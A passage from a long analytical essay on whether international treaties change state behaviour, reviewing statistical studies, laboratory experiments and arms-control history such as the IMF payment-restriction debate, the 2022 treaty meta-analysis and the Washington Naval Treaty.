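|---|---|---|
| Simmons' original approach | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| The same, with a different standard formula for probabilities | 22 | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons' model with von Stein's simpler adjustment for time | 12.4 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's selection model | 12.9 | −3.5 to 28.5 |
| Matching similar countries | 24.2 | 3.9 to 43.1 |

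Most of the drop comes from the adjustment for time. Simmons had used flexible curves to describe how the risk of a new restriction falls with time since the last one, while von Stein used two yes-or-no variables. With those two variables, Simmons' own model produces almost the same estimate as von Stein's, without any correction for selection. Simmons and Hopkins also ran von Stein's model without the correction, and the estimate rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points.

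But if a reasonable change in the treatment of time can halve the estimate, readers have little reason to prefer the larger number. Simmons and Hopkins accept that either choice is defensible. They add that even the smallest estimate matters in practice, because it implies that a country one year past its last restriction has a 24% chance of restricting payments again if it has not joined and an 11% chance if it has.

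They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. Its equation for joining includes a variable that marks the years after a country joined. Only countries that have joined can have this mark, so the variable already contains the outcome the equation is supposed to predict. The model assigned 1,232 observations a probability of joining above 99.9999%. Software may still print estimates in such cases, but they are not correct.

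Simmons and Hopkins then tried to find countries comparable to those that joined. They divided the data into six-year windows and identified 66 in which a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year. They had 1,634 other windows for comparison, but most were useless because the countries in them were so unlikely to join. The average estimated probability of joining was 43% for the countries that joined and 2% for the rest.

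They therefore matched each joining country with one that had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years and had a similar probability of joining. They also looked for signs of a general willingness to open the economy, such as free movement of capital and GATT membership. After matching, the two groups were similar on these measures. The countries that joined were 17.7 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the year they joined and 24.2 points less likely a year later. The margin of error for the first estimate just includes zero.

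The second figure's interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1, so it fits von Stein's 13 points as well as the original result, which Simmons and Hopkins say it supports. They could also match only 42 to 47 of the 66 joining countries, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. The countries they dropped may have been the most eager to join, since no country outside the treaty resembled them. Matching also can't balance factors that researchers haven't measured, such as a finance minister's private determination to keep payments free.

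Their theoretical point is stronger. Von Stein treated screening and constraint as rival explanations, but the same treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. Ratification takes political effort, so governments that expect to comply are more likely to join. Years later, in a crisis, one of them may be tempted to restrict payments. Because it has staked its reputation on the rule, it will try harder to avoid doing so than a government that never made the commitment.

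In von Stein's model, the effect falls to about one point once a country has gone two years without restrictions, so the rule seems to matter most when a country could easily relapse. Simmons thinks fear of a bad market reaction helps explain compliance in monetary affairs. If so, investors do part of the enforcing, with little burden to themselves, because they leave to protect their own money.

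### Human rights and a moving yardstick

Investors have less reason to leave a country because it tortures prisoners, and other governments cannot sensibly retaliate by torturing their own. Human rights treaties are therefore a test of what a legal promise achieves when little else enforces it.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over about four decades on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than countries that had not. But after Hathaway adjusted for other differences between the countries, ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected. Hathaway suggested that a government can win approval simply by joining, and may then face less pressure to reform. If nobody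 checks whether it complies, a repressive government can benefit in this way at almost no risk.

The result is hard to interpret because any other gradual change over the same decades can look like an effect of the treaty. A country ratifies a human rights treaty once and hardly ever withdraws, so its membership rarely changes more than once in the period studied. Conduct also changes slowly, and ratifications are concentrated in the later years.

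Standards for reporting abuse have risen over time. Researchers often score countries using the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose writers gained better access to information, searched harder and counted more kinds of conduct as abuse over the years. A government that mistreats the same number of prisoners every year might score 3 out of 5 in 1985, ratify a treaty in 1990 and score 2 out of 5 in 1995 because the standard has risen. A simple before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the treaty had made the government's conduct worse.

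In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss built a statistical model to correct for this. The model combines the yearly scores with records of events such as mass killings, which researchers compile later and can revise when new evidence appears. It assumes that these records have a stable meaning and allows the standard behind the yearly scores to change. The corrected estimates show respect for people's physical safety improving over recent decades instead of staying flat. The relationship between ratifying the Convention against Torture and respect for rights also changes from negative to positive.

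The correction depends on the assumption about the event records. It would be too small if researchers had also become better at finding recent massacres, and too large if they had missed many recent ones. Von Stein's objection about the IMF also applies to a positive relationship, because governments that are already improving may be the ones that ratify. Fariss' work is a good reason to doubt that these treaties make governments more brutal, but it doesn't prove that the treaties reduce brutality.

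### Wars and alliances

The laws of war allow a sharper comparison because an enemy can retaliate against some breaches but not others. In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined the intentional killing of civilians in wars between states from 1900 onwards. They found no evidence that states that had joined the relevant treaties killed fewer civilians than those that had not. Military aims explained more than treaty membership did, as armies killed more civilians when they fought wars of attrition, faced guerrillas or wanted to annex territory.

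James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), discussed earlier, also examined whether one side's conduct followed the other's. It did, and the link was strongest when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. One explanation, which Simmons sets out, is that a precise treaty defines violations for both armies and limits how they may respond. Without such a treaty, one side may regard an act as normal warfare and the other as an outrage that calls for revenge.

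A stronger link between the two sides' conduct does not always improve it. Reciprocity helps both sides keep the rules if they are already doing so, but once one side breaks them, the other becomes more likely to break them too. Morrow's result therefore supports the game theorists' account of self-enforcing agreements, including its prediction that violations can spread from one side to the other.

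The two studies are consistent if retaliation is what makes these rules work. A government decides centrally whether to use poison gas, and the enemy notices at once and can reply with gas. Individual soldiers, however, can kill civilians against orders, and an occupied country may have no means of answering in kind. But the rules were not randomly assigned to be easy or hard to enforce, and armies may also avoid gas because it is an awkward weapon. The comparison therefore suggests that enforcement matters, but it can't separate the effect of enforcement from other causes.

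Peacetime alliances show the limits of screening. According to Simmons, Andrew Long and his co-authors argue that the effort of ratifying an alliance makes the promise believable. Yet Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007) reports that about 34% of alliance treaties ended in opportunistic violation. It links these violations to changes since the alliance began, such as a shift in a member's power or in its domestic political institutions. A government can be sincere when it signs and still face a different choice twenty years later, perhaps under a different ruler.

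The figure of 34% describes how alliances end. It is not the rate at which allies failed to fight when war came, because an alliance may last for decades without a war. It also does not measure the effect of alliances, because it does not compare allies with states that cooperated without a treaty. A promise with a one in three chance of ending badly may still be better than no promise.

### Cigarette smoking before and after a treaty

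Some treaties have so many members that hardly any non-members remain for comparison. The World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco convention, adopted in May 2003, had 181 parties by 2019. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared countries with their own past, using cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries that together accounted for over 95% of the world total.

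They used two methods. In the first, an interrupted time series, they projected the trend from before 2003 and tested whether consumption departed from it afterwards. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so they needed to see whether it began to fall faster. In the second, they estimated how much people in each country would have smoked after 2003 without the treaty, based on how smoking there had moved with the country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development before then.

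Neither method showed a significant change in the worldwide decline. The result was the same when the team moved the starting point to 1999, the year negotiations began, or to the year the treaty bound each country. It ran 42 other checks.

The global result concealed differences between regions. In high-income and European countries, people came to smoke over 1,000 fewer cigarettes per adult each year than the second model predicted, while in low- and middle-income and Asian countries they smoked over 500 more. One possible cause is leakage. Hoffman and colleagues note that strict rules in one country may encourage companies to move to countries with fewer rules. But the study did not trace what companies did, so it cannot rule out other explanations.

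The design cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of anything else that changed smoking around the world at about the same time. For example, if tobacco companies responded to the treaty by marketing more aggressively in Asia, the added smoking might have offset reductions the treaty caused everywhere, leaving no detectable change in the total. The second model could also miss part of the treaty's effect because it uses facts about each country's tobacco industry to predict smoking. If the treaty changed the industry, the prediction already includes some of that effect.

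National studies found that the tobacco taxes, smoke-free workplaces and advertising bans the treaty recommends reduce smoking when governments fully carry them out. Yet when Hoffman and colleagues wrote, a third of the world's population was still not protected by any of the WHO's six priority measures. The problem seems to be what governments did after joining. Chayes and Chayes would suspect a lack of money and trained officials, while Downs and colleagues would suspect that governments had little to lose by doing nothing. The consumption figures do not show which explanation is right.

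### Pooling the evidence

The same research group, based mainly at York University in Canada, then published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), an attempt to combine all the statistical evidence on treaties. Steven Hoffman, who led the ten-year project, describes the search in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to be pooled. In all, the evidence covered 53 treaties.

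The studies measured things as different as trade flows, torture and air pollution, so the team converted the results to a common scale, the Z statistic, and averaged them within six policy areas. This technique is called meta-analysis. For trade and finance, the average effect was clearly in the intended direction. The team found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the best performers included the GATT, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Treaty of Asunción, which founded a South American trade bloc.

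The team also compared four kinds of provision in the treaties outside trade and finance:

| Provision | What it provides for | Did treaties that had it do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Members share information | No clear difference |
| Oversight | Somebody monitors members' conduct | No clear difference |
| Complaint | Somebody hears grievances | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | An authority can penalise a violator, for instance by fining or expelling it | Yes |

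Poirier and Hoffman conclude from this, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. This is the most direct statistical support for the view that treaties need penalties, so the evidence behind it deserves a closer look.

### How many treaties lie behind the enforcement result

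Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* reports a count of the provisions, which shows how little the team had to work with.

| Policy area | Treaties evaluated | Treaties with enforcement provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, only two of 33 treaties had enforcement provisions, and both concerned the environment. The finding that enforcement improves treaties outside trade and finance therefore rests on two treaties at most. Several studies of the same treaty can measure its effect more precisely, but they cannot show whether a third treaty with such provisions would also work.

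The comparison also mixes up enforcement and subject. Both treaties with penalties are environmental, but only three of the 31 without penalties are. If environmental treaties differ from human rights treaties for any other reason, the difference may look like an effect of enforcement. Comparing only the five environmental treaties would avoid this problem but leave almost no data. Even if the two with penalties had the best results of the five, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten.

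The Kyoto Protocol was among the treaties in the review and has an enforcement system, so it was probably one of the two. Russia's emissions collapsed before ratification, and a study that doesn't account for this may attribute to Kyoto, and so to its enforcement system, cuts that would have happened anyway.

Selection affects the choice of provisions as well as the choice to join. A government that expects to comply has little to fear from penalties and may readily accept them, so a treaty with penalties would show good results because it attracted willing members. But if negotiators add penalties mainly where they expect cheating, enforcement will look less useful than it is. We cannot tell from the pooled results which bias is larger, because few of the underlying studies were designed to explain why treaties had the provisions they did.

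Trade and finance offer far more treaties to compare, since nine had enforcement provisions and eleven did not. The provisions made no difference to how well these treaties worked. "They worked regardless," Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, told the magazine Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* This better comparison therefore counts against the headline advice.

Trade treaties may still depend on some enforcement, since the team counted only penalties that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Human rights treaties may need formal provisions more than trade treaties do, because governments can easily retaliate with tariffs when a partner breaks a trade treaty but cannot easily do the same over human rights violations. This explanation fits the results for both kinds of treaty, but the team did not test it.

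The weak results for transparency and oversight also need careful interpretation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, faster detection supports an agreement only if a punishment follows. Among the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, at most two could combine monitoring with formal penalties. The team therefore mostly observed monitoring without formal penalties and could learn little about the effect of combining them.

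### What counts as success

The good result for trade and finance does not extend to every agreement in that field. In *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki pooled 2,107 estimates from 74 studies of agreements that protect foreign investors, and found an effect on foreign investment small enough to treat as zero. Many of these agreements let an investor take a government to arbitration, which is stronger enforcement than most treaties offer. Both results can be right, because most of these agreements link only two states, while Hoffman's team studied treaties with more than two members.

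Investment agreements may still make governments treat investors better even if they don't attract new investment, which depends on companies that are not parties to the treaty. Enforcement can therefore secure compliance without producing the benefit governments hoped for. Economists have published over 2,500 estimates of the WTO's effect on trade. The average is positive, but the estimates vary widely and some are negative.

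Among human rights treaties, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies linked it to lower ratings based on Amnesty International's reports, no improvement in health and more child labour. Hoffman's team suggests, much as Hathaway did, that repressive governments join for the diplomatic rewards. That is possible, but Fariss found that this kind of rating became stricter over time. Nearly all governments also ratified the convention within a few years of its adoption in 1989, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

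Studies of the Convention against Torture disagree. One found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely. Averaging the two results would suggest that the treaty has no effect, which neither study found.

Poirier and Hoffman report that the GATT, though a trade treaty, was linked to one of the largest falls in child labour. Trade may have made families richer, so that they sent their children to school, or the countries that joined may already have been growing and industrialising. If such selection explains part of this result, it probably also explains part of the treaty's success in trade.

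### What a Z statistic hides

A Z statistic is normally an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant by the usual standard. The statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, but not the effect's size.

The IMF dispute shows how much this matters. Dividing each estimate by the standard error implied by its interval gives its Z statistic. Simmons' original approach gives a reduction of 26 points and a Z of about 8.5. Matching gives almost the same reduction, 24 points, but a Z of only about 2.4. Simmons' model with the simpler adjustment for time and von Stein's selection model both give a reduction of about 13 points, but their Z statistics are roughly 5.4 and 1.6. A reader who saw only the Z statistics would conclude that these studies disagreed sharply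 about the treaty's effect, and would rank the estimate with the simpler time adjustment well above the matching estimate, which is about twice as large.

This favours subjects with plentiful and exact data. Customs offices record the monetary value of trade between every pair of countries every year. Researchers who study torture often have a single score from one to five per country and year, based on reports of conduct that governments try to hide. Even if a trade treaty and a human rights treaty had equally important effects, the trade treaty would tend to get the higher Z. Some of the gap between policy areas may therefore reflect data quality.

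Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) originally planned, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, to express each result as a standardised mean difference. This measures the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of outcomes within them. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. They also said they would be liberal about pooling different populations, treaties and outcomes, and would use the variation between studies to check whether pooling had made sense.

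A statistically insignificant result can also mean that researchers have too little data. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge this, writing that many treaties either have not worked or have lacked rigorous study. The title of the 2022 paper, which states that treaties "have mostly failed", omits the second possibility. It fairly describes what 82 studies could demonstrate but overstates what is known about some 250,000 treaties, of which the team could evaluate 53.

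### Smaller groups and early effects

Treaties negotiated in economic organisations such as the WTO did better than those from United Nations agencies and human rights organisations. Smaller negotiations also tended to produce better results, and Poirier says groups of fewer than about five countries were more successful. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that when negotiators need every country's consent, they weaken the text to satisfy each additional country.

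This is consistent with the argument that states fill large treaties with shallow obligations. But small groups often negotiate about trade, while the United Nations often deals with human rights, so the effect of a treaty's size is hard to separate from the effects of its subject and organisation. Neighbours with similar interests may also form small groups because they already cooperate well. Excluding the most reluctant states would then improve the treaty's record without changing how those states behave.

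The measured effect also depends on the date from which researchers start measuring. Hoffman writes that studies found the largest effects around signature, much smaller ones at ratification and none when the treaty entered into force. The team concludes that negotiations change governments through persuasion, publicity and contact between officials, and that the later legal steps add less. The tobacco study by members of the same team does not support this, since it found that smoking declined no faster after either negotiation or adoption.

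Early effects could also come from selection, if governments sign a treaty when they have already begun to change their policies, or from governments preparing for obligations they expect to take on. In the IMF data, the matched countries that later joined used restrictions slightly less often over the four years before joining, going from 70.5% of the time to 65.9%. Simmons and Hopkins regard such early compliance as an effect of the treaty, since a government that plans to stake its reputation on a rule has reason to make sure it can comply.

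*Before ratification*, a study of trade agreements between richer and poorer countries, identifies an incentive that exists only between signature and ratification. A government that has signed still needs its partner to ratify, so it may adopt policies that please influential groups in the partner country. Developing countries did introduce emission standards for cars during this period. If this incentive is the main reason for early effects, persuasion has little to do with them. Researchers who measure changes only from ratification onward will miss these effects, because governments make the changes while the partner can still withhold the agreement's benefits.

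## Experiments on punishment, joining and broken promises

Experiments can avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which players can punish cheats. Survey researchers likewise tell only some respondents that a policy breaks a treaty.

### Paying to punish a free rider

In a public-goods game, each player can keep money or put it into a common fund that benefits everyone. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; final paper published in 2000) reports the best-known version, run with 112 students. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens per round. Each token put into the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 32 tokens. A player who gave nothing while the others gave everything finished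 with 44.

In half of the rounds, players could also punish each other. After seeing what the others had given, a player could pay one token to destroy 10% of another player's earnings from that round, or pay more to destroy more. Three players who spent one token each could cut a free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 31, which is less than the free rider would have earned by cooperating.

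The students both contributed and punished, although standard theory predicts that purely selfish players would do neither. Punishing in the tenth and last round gains a selfish player nothing, so nobody would do it. Players who foresee this have no reason to contribute in the last round or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one.

| Tokens contributed, out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
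|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New random group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. In the groups that stayed together, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of their earnings. Fehr and Gächter think anger drives people to punish even when they gain nothing from it. If they are right, finding people willing to pay to punish may be less of a problem than game theory suggests.

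But in this game, a player could spend one token to destroy more than four of a free rider's tokens, and was safe from retaliation because the free rider never learned who had spent it.

In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish those who had punished them. Players retaliated after about a quarter of punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a punishment game in 16 places. In some of them, players often punished people who had given more than they had, perhaps out of revenge. Average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. A government under sanctions knows who imposed them, so games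 with retaliation resemble international politics more closely than games without it.

### When pledges hold without penalties

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in which they could not punish each other. Each group of ten had to buy enough poker chips to prevent a catastrophe that would cost every player about €15. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each chip also paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

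When players knew that 150 chips would prevent the catastrophe, 18 of 20 groups succeeded, and 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged. Half of these groups knew only that the catastrophe would cost between €10 and €20, and they did as well as the rest. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and all of them failed. Their members pledged about 16 chips each and gave about eight.

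The players' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players have given 15 chips each. The tenth can save €6 by giving nothing but will then lose €15, so breaking the pledge brings its own penalty. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* had shown in theory that fear of a known threshold could enforce an agreement this way.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth about €0.15 to each player, on top of the €0.05 each player receives for every chip. Someone who spends €1 on a chip therefore gets back €0.20, although the ten players together get back €2. The players are in a prisoner's dilemma again, and a pledge does not change those incentives.

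Cooperation can survive some uncertainty about where the threshold lies. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how wide the range of possible thresholds could become before cooperation should fail, and found that players' behaviour changed sharply around that point. Even a very uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to the survey of earlier experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

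When the threshold is known, one unreliable member can also make the whole group fail. Two of the 200 players who knew the threshold gave far less than they had pledged, and each caused the catastrophe for their group.

### Penalties for staying outside

The coalition model predicts that few states will join a demanding treaty voluntarily. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested this prediction in the laboratory in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* and largely confirmed it. When they required every player to take part in talks about a common minimum contribution, groups often came close to the best possible result. States can't be forced to negotiate, but other states can penalize them for staying away.

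Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested trade penalties on 600 students in groups of five. In each round a player could contribute, which gave each of the five players 2 tokens, or refuse and keep 5. Players also earned tokens by trading with one another. A group could keep trade separate from contributions or link the two. If it linked them, contributors and refusers lost all their trade with each other.

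The link therefore harmed both sides, as a real trade war would. Nordhaus leaves this out of his model of climate clubs by assuming that outsiders have agreed not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that such a promise would not be credible.

With retaliation, whether a player earns more by contributing or refusing depends on what the others do. When trade was worth 3 tokens per partner, a player whose four partners all contributed earned 22 by contributing and 13 by refusing. If none of the partners contributed, the player earned 2 by contributing and 17 by refusing.

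Barrett and Dannenberg varied the value of trade and the voting rule. In some groups, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. In others, the link required three or four votes out of five, and those who voted for it had to contribute. The table shows the last five of 25 rounds.

| Value of trade | Votes needed for the link | Groups that used it | Players contributing with the link | Players contributing without it |
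|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | One | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| High | Three, with commitment | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| Low | One | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Low | Four, with commitment | 75% | 100% | 25% |

The last two columns exaggerate the effect of penalties, because groups chose whether to use them and the more cooperative groups may have been more willing to do so. The comparison between voting rules is more reliable, since players did not choose their rule. When trade was worth little and one vote was enough, every group tried the link at the first opportunity. Players then averaged 10.8 tokens per round, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned without it. Groups rarely recovered after a failed attempt. The groups that needed four committed votes took longer to start, but almost everyone contributed once they did.

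If a few states impose trade penalties before enough others join them, they may therefore lose trade and gain little. They can reduce this risk by agreeing to start the penalties only once enough states have joined.

### One rule for everyone or separate pledges

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) studied what states should negotiate about. Their 500 participants in Munich, mostly students, played in groups of four and had three minutes to negotiate contributions to a common project. In the main experiment, the players differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the project.

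Some groups made separate pledges, as countries do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Others tried to agree on a package that set a different contribution for each player and took effect only if everyone in the talks accepted it. In the remaining groups, each player proposed a minimum contribution for all participants, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone. Players could stay out of the talks, but more than 80% took part under every design. The table gives contributions as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

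| What players negotiated | Enforced | Not enforced | Gain from enforcement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges | 45% | 34% | 11 |
| Tailored package | 48% | 34% | 14 |
| Common minimum | 83% | 52% | 31 |

The common minimum did better without enforcement than the other two designs did with it. If a player receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the project, raising a separate pledge by one token means that player contributes 1 more and gets back 0.4. Raising the common minimum by one token makes all four players contribute one more, so the same player contributes 1 more and gets back 1.6. Players therefore had a reason to promise more under the common minimum, and enforcing those promises could secure larger contributions than enforcing low pledges.

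The tailored package failed mainly because only 43% of the negotiations produced a deal. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, equal shares became the obvious solution and the package did as well as the common minimum.

Players partly kept their unenforced pledges. Those who negotiated a common minimum pledged 78% of the ideal amount and gave 52%, while those who made separate pledges pledged 65% and gave 34%. Breaking a pledge did not trigger a catastrophe, and the groups changed every round, so players could not expect the same people to reciprocate later. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that many people keep promises, at least in part, even when they would gain by breaking them.

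The weakness of the common minimum is that the most reluctant participant sets it. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that among 192 countries some would always block an ambitious policy, and suggest starting with a club of major economies.

*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) tested the idea in a more realistic setting. At six universities in Germany and Switzerland, 120 students represented ten countries in day-long conferences. At each university, one committee negotiated separate emission cuts and the other negotiated a single carbon price. The carbon price produced average cuts of about 20% between 2030 and 2050, compared with about 5% for separate pledges. With only six conferences, this difference could be due to chance, although the gap for 2050 alone was statistically significant.

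More countries supported the carbon price (93%) than the separate pledges (80%), which surprised Hofmann and colleagues. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered to join in return for a lower price, so some of the support was won by weakening the agreement. The organisers told both committees that commitments were binding, so the conferences measured what delegates would promise but did not test whether they would keep those promises.

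Hofmann and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg imitated the Paris Agreement's cycle of pledges and reviews. The pledges did not raise contributions over time.

### Do voters mind a broken treaty?

Xinyuan Dai's theory that voters can enforce treaties depends on whether voters object to the breach itself. An ordinary opinion poll cannot show this, because people who oppose a breach may simply dislike the policy. In *Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs* (2008), the political scientist Michael Tomz therefore described the same policy to different people but told only some of them that it would violate international law. Those who were told this were far more likely to oppose the policy. Tomz also tested British members of parliament.

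People might object to a policy because it is illegal or because it puts their country out of step with others. *Public Preferences for International Law*, a survey experiment in Japan, tested these reasons separately by telling some respondents that a practice broke a binding commitment and others that similar countries did not follow it. The legal information changed opinions more. The same article cites work by Dustin Tingley and Tomz, who found that Americans were more willing to support trade sanctions against countries that had violated international environmental law. Voters may therefore make it harder for their government to break agreements and easier for it to punish other states that do.

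However, many voters already have opinions on the policy. Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) reports a survey experiment on trade restrictions that separated respondents with a view on trade from those without one. People who favoured or opposed restrictions reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement, and only those without a view reacted clearly. This makes voters weak enforcers where a treaty is most controversial, because supporters of a breach will forgive it and opponents would have objected anyway. The remaining voters may care too little about the subject to notice the breach.

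Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, argue that a leader accused of a violation chooses a response to protect the part of the government's image that its supporters value most, such as its morality, competence, respect for law or loyalty to its own side. In many survey experiments, respondents read that a policy is illegal but don't hear the government's reply, so these experiments probably overstate how strongly voters would react to a real breach.

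### From students to officials

A laboratory game can show that a rule changes behaviour when everything else stays the same, and why, but not how much the rule would change a government's behaviour. Fehr and Gächter's students earned an average of $34 for about two hours and answered to nobody, whereas a minister has advisers, voters and an industry to satisfy. Model United Nations delegates are a little closer to real negotiators. Their separate pledges mostly resembled those that the countries they represented had made under the Paris Agreement. But the delegates had researched those countries' positions beforehand, so the resemblance may show only that they prepared well.

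The design of the games limits what they can show about treaties more than the choice of players does. Players usually learned at the end of each round what the others had contributed, and they could not cheat in secret or use a breach to gain a permanent advantage. The experiments are therefore a better guide to agreements on tariffs and emissions than to those on hidden weapons programmes.

In *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015) describe an experiment with 95 members of the American policy elite, who were less willing to join an agreement if compliance seemed unlikely. Formal enforcement did not explain their reluctance. The participants answered hypothetical questions, so they may have been more scrupulous than they would be in office. If real officials think the same way, states that expect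 to break a treaty will tend to stay out of it even when it has no penalties.

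## Case histories of arms control: cheating, detection and withdrawal

In most of the laboratory games, players learned after every round who had cheated. Governments that agree to limit weapons rarely detect cheating so easily, because a rival can hide a laboratory or understate the weight of a ship. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection alone was not enough, because a government tempted to cheat will also consider what the others would do if they caught it. They might doubt the evidence, balk at the expense of rearming or be reluctant to admit that their treaty had failed.

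Arms control agreements are uncommon. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

### Warships between the world wars

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race in battleships. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons. The parties had to scrap many ships and, with a few exceptions, could not start new capital ships for ten years. They also had to tell each other the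 size of each replacement ship, but no inspector could check the figures.

Downs and colleagues cite the treaty as an example of deliberate cheating and list five overweight ships, but the treaty's dates and clauses clearly support the charge for only two.

| Ship | Limit that applied | Reported excess | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington and Saratoga (United States) | 33,000 tons | About 3,000 tons each | Disputed |
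| Atago (Japan) | 10,000 tons | 20% above announced size | Yes |
| Gorizia (Italy) | 10,000 tons | 20% above announced size | Yes |
| Yamato (Japan) | None | 95% above announced size, with 18-inch guns | No |

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which therefore expired for every party on 31 December 1936. The tonnage limits in the 1930 London treaty expired on the same day, and Japan refused to sign the treaty that replaced them. Japan hid the size of the battleship Yamato from its rivals, but no treaty limited the size of its battleships when it began building the ship in November 1937. Japanese designers had started work on the Yamato while the Washington treaty was in force, but that treaty restricted building and acquiring ships, not designing them.

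The two American ships are a harder case. Each party could convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but the US Navy's conversions were about 36,000 tons each. The Navy relied on another clause, which allowed up to 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack when a party rebuilt a ship it had kept. That clause's references to "retained" ships and "existing tonnage" suggest that the negotiators meant later refits, not ships still under construction. The American reading was strained, but no other party challenged it.

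Treaty tonnage also left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* describes a 1922 plan for these carriers with a normal displacement of 38,830 tons, or 33,000 under the treaty's definition. A ship can therefore look thousands of tons over the limit because a writer used a different measure.

The cruisers are clearer cases, since Japan and Italy had announced both at about the legal maximum. The British reportedly worked out the Gorizia's true weight in 1936, when an explosion forced the ship into dock at Gibraltar, and chose not to raise the matter. Downs and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

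Downs and colleagues also mention fortifications on Pacific islands that Japan governed for the League of Nations. These islands are not on the treaty's list of places where new bases were forbidden. The League's terms banned fortifications there, so building them would have broken those terms rather than the treaty.

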